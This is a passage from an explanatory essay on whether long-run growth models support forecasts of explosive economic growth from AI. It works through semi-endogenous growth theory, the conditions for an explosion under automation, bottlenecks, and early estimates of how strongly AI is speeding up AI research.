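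She could protect the hyperbolic model by widening its range of outcomes, so that a slow decade had, say, a 40% chance. Her probability for the model would then fall only to 44%. But if the model makes slow growth nearly as likely as its rival does, it also gives her less reason to expect fast growth in the next decade. All three defences involve this trade-off, because each makes recent growth less damaging to the model by weakening its predictions.

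## Does the step from past growth to AI assume what it is meant to show?

The usual explanation is that growth stopped accelerating because extra output stopped producing extra people. This reconciles the slowdown with the theory that people and ideas once drove each other's growth, but it weakens the forecast. A curve fitted to the centuries when that feedback operated applies to the future only if something else, most obviously AI, takes over the role of population growth.

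### One theory for both records

The explanation comes from *semi-endogenous* growth models, in which research drives technology but each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. With A for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers,

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, improving technology by 1% takes the same effort however advanced it already is. The further φ is below 1, the more quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

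Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which means

growth rate of technology = λ/(1−φ) × growth rate of researchers

The quantity λ/(1−φ) is the *return to research*, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It is about 0.32 in the US data from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. A research workforce growing 4% a year then produces technology growth of about 1.3% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

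For most of history, better technology fed more people and so increased the number of potential researchers. Charles Jones's 2001 model covers both this period and the modern one. In the model, a higher wage makes it easier for poor families to afford children, but it also raises the income that parents give up to spend time on them. The first effect is stronger at low incomes and the second at high ones. Deaths also fall as income rises.

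Jones chose the model's constants so that population growth is about zero at an income of $250 a year in 1990 dollars, about 2% at $2,800 and zero again at $50,000. The figures at both ends are rough guesses, but the rise and fall between them represents the demographic transition. As long as population growth rises with income, technology and population speed each other up. Once population growth starts to fall, technology growth slows towards a steady path. The same equations therefore produce both thousands of years of acceleration and its eventual end.

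This also answers the common objection that if people produce ideas, growth should be five times as fast as in 1900, since the world has about five times as many people. In a semi-endogenous model, research keeps getting harder, so it takes ever more researchers just to keep growth constant. Growth speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster.

The model can also explain why slower US population growth did not reduce growth in output per person. The share of people doing research rose, so the number of researchers kept growing quickly. That share can't rise forever, which is one reason to take stagnation seriously. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent decades.

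### Why the curve can't date the restart

Roodman's equation is a simplified version of a model in which more output leads to more people. Extending it past 2019 therefore estimates how fast growth would rise if output still created new workers and researchers as it once did. For this reason, Davidson declines to derive a date from it.

The growth record up to 2019 would be the same whether AI becomes able to replace researchers in 2035 or in 2095, so a curve fitted to that record can't show whether accelerating growth would restart early or late.

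The curve predicts explosive growth by mid-century only because it assumes the loop is already running. If only AI can restart the loop, the prediction depends on AI arriving, so it can't be evidence that AI capable of causing the explosion will arrive by then. Davidson's later dates, which come from correcting the curve's starting growth rate, have the same problem.

His own conclusion is not circular because it is conditional. He thinks the long-run models alone do not justify expecting faster growth this century, but would if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

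### The condition for an explosion

To see what the conditional claim depends on, suppose that AI can do all research and some share of other work. Let K be capital, including the computers that run AI workers. Let b be the share of work that only humans can do, weighted by what it earns, and keep the number of humans fixed. Leaving out constants that only set the pace,

output = A × K^(1−b)

yearly gain in technology = A^φ × K^λ

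yearly gain in capital = s × output

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Dividing each gain by the level it adds to gives the growth rates of technology and capital:

g_A = K^λ / A^(1−φ)

g_K = s × A / K^b

The equation for g_A is the semi-endogenous one with capital in place of researchers.

Growth keeps accelerating if both rates rise. Capital growth rises when A grows faster than K^b, that is, when g_A is greater than b × g_K. Technology growth rises when λ × g_K is greater than (1−φ) × g_A. With φ below 1, both are true when

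b < g_A / g_K < λ/(1−φ)

Some ratio of the two growth rates can satisfy this only if

λ/(1−φ) > b

If this condition holds, the economy moves into that range by itself. When technology grows too fast relative to capital, g_A falls and g_K rises. When it grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Growth then rises with a power of output, as in the basic hyperbolic equation, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the return to research is less than b, growth slows.

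With b = 0, the condition is that λ/(1−φ) is above zero, which holds for every φ below 1 as long as more research produces any additional progress. The supply of machine researchers grows fast enough to compensate, however quickly ideas become harder to find. The assumption of full automation therefore guarantees the explosion, and the derivation does not use the B that Roodman estimated from history.

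Historical or modern data matter more if some work remains human. With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, which correspond to the US data, the return to research is 1/3.1, and the economy explodes only if b is below about 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same condition with different symbols. They take labour's present share as 0.7, so in this model AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the work that people now do outside research.

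Meeting the condition doesn't mean that explosive growth comes soon. With b = 0, the scale effect works out as

B = λ / (λ + 2 − φ)

If λ and φ are both 1, this gives B = 0.5, the same as in Roodman's toy economy, which helps check the algebra. With φ = −2.1, B is only 0.20. The table uses the US values of λ and φ and starts from output growth of 3% a year.

| Share of work only humans can do (b) | Scale effect (B) | Years for growth to rise from 3% to 30% |
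|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | about 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | about 210 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | about 350 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | about 1,800 |
| 0.4 | below zero | never; growth slows |

Even if full automation arrived today, growth starting from 3% would not reach 30% until the late 22nd century. Explosive growth by 2100 would need a higher return to research or a jump in growth when automation arrives.

The derivation has other limits. It ignores wear and tear on capital, keeps the saving rate and the division of capital between research and production fixed, and treats λ and φ as constant however far technology advances. Land and other resources that investment can't expand also belong in b, so b might not reach zero even if machines could do every job. If people remain necessary for half of research, the effective λ halves, which lowers the threshold for b from 0.32 to 0.16.

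### The case for a jump in growth

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could jump without improvements in technology. If investment can buy AI workers as well as machines, output can grow as fast as investment allows, and the growth rate depends mainly on what an AI worker costs.

In their calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, by combining the price of computing hardware with a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, an economy needs to save about 20% of its output, similar to past saving rates in Western countries. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, the economy would have to save all its output. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AI software can match the efficiency of the brain.

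They also point out that automating a large share of work within a few years would cause a surge in output, which might be temporary. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. That is higher than Davidson's estimate of about 30%, although both estimates rely on similar growth models.

Erdil and Besiroglu think history supports their theory. They say semi-endogenous models fit the acceleration before the demographic transition, the lack of acceleration since, and the fact that long-run growth has stayed close to the fastest rates of population growth. But they add that their basic argument remains persuasive even if the theory describes economic history poorly. That argument depends on what AI could do and what it would cost, so the historical fit adds little for a forecaster who already accepts those premises.

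### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The equation for output lets capital make up for almost any shortage of human work. With b = 0.05, a millionfold increase in capital raises output about 500,000-fold. Real production may be less flexible. A hospital with a thousand times as many scanners but the same number of surgeons cannot perform a thousand times as many operations unless machines can also perform surgery.

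Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this the central issue in their work on AI and growth. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, automated research can produce a singularity under some conditions, but tasks that are essential and hard to improve can limit growth across the whole economy, even when machines do nearly everything. This would also explain why growth has not kept accelerating through two centuries of automation.

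Suppose humans must do 5% of the labour that goes into every product. If machines take over the other 95%, all workers can move to the remaining tasks, and output can rise at most twentyfold. That rules out infinite output, but a twentyfold rise at 30% a year takes more than eleven years, so it would still count as explosive growth by Davidson's definition. If the human part were 50%, output could only double, which takes less than three years at that rate.

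Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many arguments about bottlenecks give no such numbers. The criticism is fair, since a forecast of slow growth would still be wrong if the limit binds only after output has risen a hundredfold. However, those who expect an explosion don't know the size of the human part either. It depends on AI, on physical production and on whether people will accept machines in certain roles, so we can't determine it from population figures from before 1900.

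Research may have bottlenecks of its own. Benjamin Jones argues in a 2025 review of AI in research and development that extra computing power becomes less valuable if the number of human researchers does not keep up. An AI system that writes code a hundred times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and perhaps for a person to decide which ones are worth running.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to forecasts of runaway AI progress, which is that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The constant φ in the model above already allows for this. When all work is automated, diminishing returns delay the explosion but don't prevent it, because the economy keeps building more machines to do research. The delay can still be very long, as the first row of the table shows, so the objection is stronger against forecasts of an explosion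 this century than against the possibility of one.

It is stronger still if the number of computers stays fixed and only the software improves. The research workforce then grows only as fast as better software increases the work each computer does. If that work rises in proportion to the quality of the software, the return to research has to exceed 1, a much higher threshold than 0.32.

Small changes in these values can change the forecast dramatically. In the table, moving b from 0.3 to 0.4 turns an eventual explosion into a slowdown. This is a good reason to distrust precise predictions, but not to prefer a forecast of constant growth. As Davidson notes, most models that explain technological progress, rather than taking it as given, produce constant growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. One exception is a model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms appear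 at the rate needed to keep growth steady. But it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many industries are becoming more concentrated.

### Measuring the loop in AI research

Economists have begun to estimate the loop directly in AI development, where better AI helps find better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether this loop could make AI progress speed up without more human researchers or computing power. They find that it probably could not at present, though it seems to be getting stronger.

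The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score for an AI system's capability. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a system to a given score. In recent years efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing power for experiments. The return to research is therefore about 1.

With a return of 1, progress accelerates only if doubling algorithmic efficiency more than doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

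To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, evidence that AI sped up engineering work was inconclusive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

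The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on the engineers' own impressions, and it combines a survey about one Claude model with the score of another. Faster engineering also raises total research effort less than proportionally, because research needs computing power too. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of at most twofold. If the true gain were twofold, the 9% would fall to about 4%.

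But the figure may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first eight points made engineers 1.4 times as fast and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 13% per point, close to the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table keeps research effort tripling each year and changes only the growth in algorithmic efficiency, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

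| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.4 | about 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | Initial training | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 | about 7% |

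With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the paper's conclusion reverses. The rows are not equally suitable, since they cover different kinds of progress, and research effort may have grown faster than threefold in the period used for the last row. Still, the available data can't show with any confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on.

The paper also suggests estimating the effect of better AI from research budgets. Under its assumptions, the effect equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a factor of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Running AI would then have to take up at least half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. The factor comes from a 2023 study and is out of date, and no company publishes the spending share.

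Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which the lines of code that each engineer adds per day rise about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures are evidence that researchers use AI much more, but weaker evidence that they make discoveries faster, since researchers can spend more and write more code without a matching increase in how quickly they find better algorithms.

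Computing power may also limit the loop. Some studies find that many algorithmic improvements give their full benefit only in very large models, so progress could stall if companies stopped building larger ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

But rising revenue could pay for more chips and data, which would strengthen the loop. In the paper's extended model, growth accelerates only if the effects of all the loops add up to more than 1. At 9% per point, the loop through algorithms contributes about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Nobody has measured their strength well. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous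 three years.

Acceleration in AI research would not necessarily produce explosive economic growth either. AI might become very good at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a training program run faster, but improve far less at the varied work that makes up most of GWP. Even a dramatic acceleration of that kind would not meet the definition of transformative AI used in this debate.

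In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. Better estimates would come from companies' spending records and from experiments that vary researchers' access to AI, neither of which requires assumptions about economic growth before 1900.

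### What the historical record still contributes

The long record is still useful evidence that a loop between people and ideas can accelerate growth. In Jones's model, the loop does so only if the return to research exceeds land's share of output, which he sets at about a third. This is the explosion condition again, with people as the input that can grow and land as the fixed input. So if the loop caused the past acceleration, the return to research must have been above about a third.

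The fitted values of B suggest how far above. In a population living at subsistence, with land's share at one third,

B = λ − (1−φ)/3

Roodman's estimate of B for population, 0.56, gives a return to research of about 0.8 if λ is 1, and about 1.3 if λ is 0.75, the value Jones uses. Kremer's estimate, close to 1, implies almost no diminishing returns if λ is 1. All of these returns are well above the 0.32 from modern US data. With a return of 0.8, an economy with automated research could explode even if people still had to do three quarters of other work. The choice between the historical and modern figures therefore matters when automation is incomplete, but it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens once b reaches zero.

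The modern figure seems the better guide to research today, because it comes from measurements of research and productivity. The historical estimates also attribute the whole acceleration to the loop, but part of it probably had other causes. In Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the 20th century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and earlier discoveries, which help people make new ones, account for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from better rewards for inventors, such as patents and secure property rights.

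Jones adjusted those rewards from outside the model to match the population record, so the factor of 245 may also include influences the model leaves out. But without the 20th century's improvements in rewards, his simulated industrial revolution comes more than 300 years later. Adding machine researchers would not by itself repeat that part of the acceleration.

The old loop was also limited by how fast the human population grew. Even at its peak in the 1960s, growth was only fast enough to double the population in a little over thirty years, and each new person took years to raise and train. The world's AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Growth could speed up much faster than it ever did in the past if each new chip could do a researcher's work, but if chips can replace only part of that work, the human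 part could hold growth back no matter how many chips companies install.
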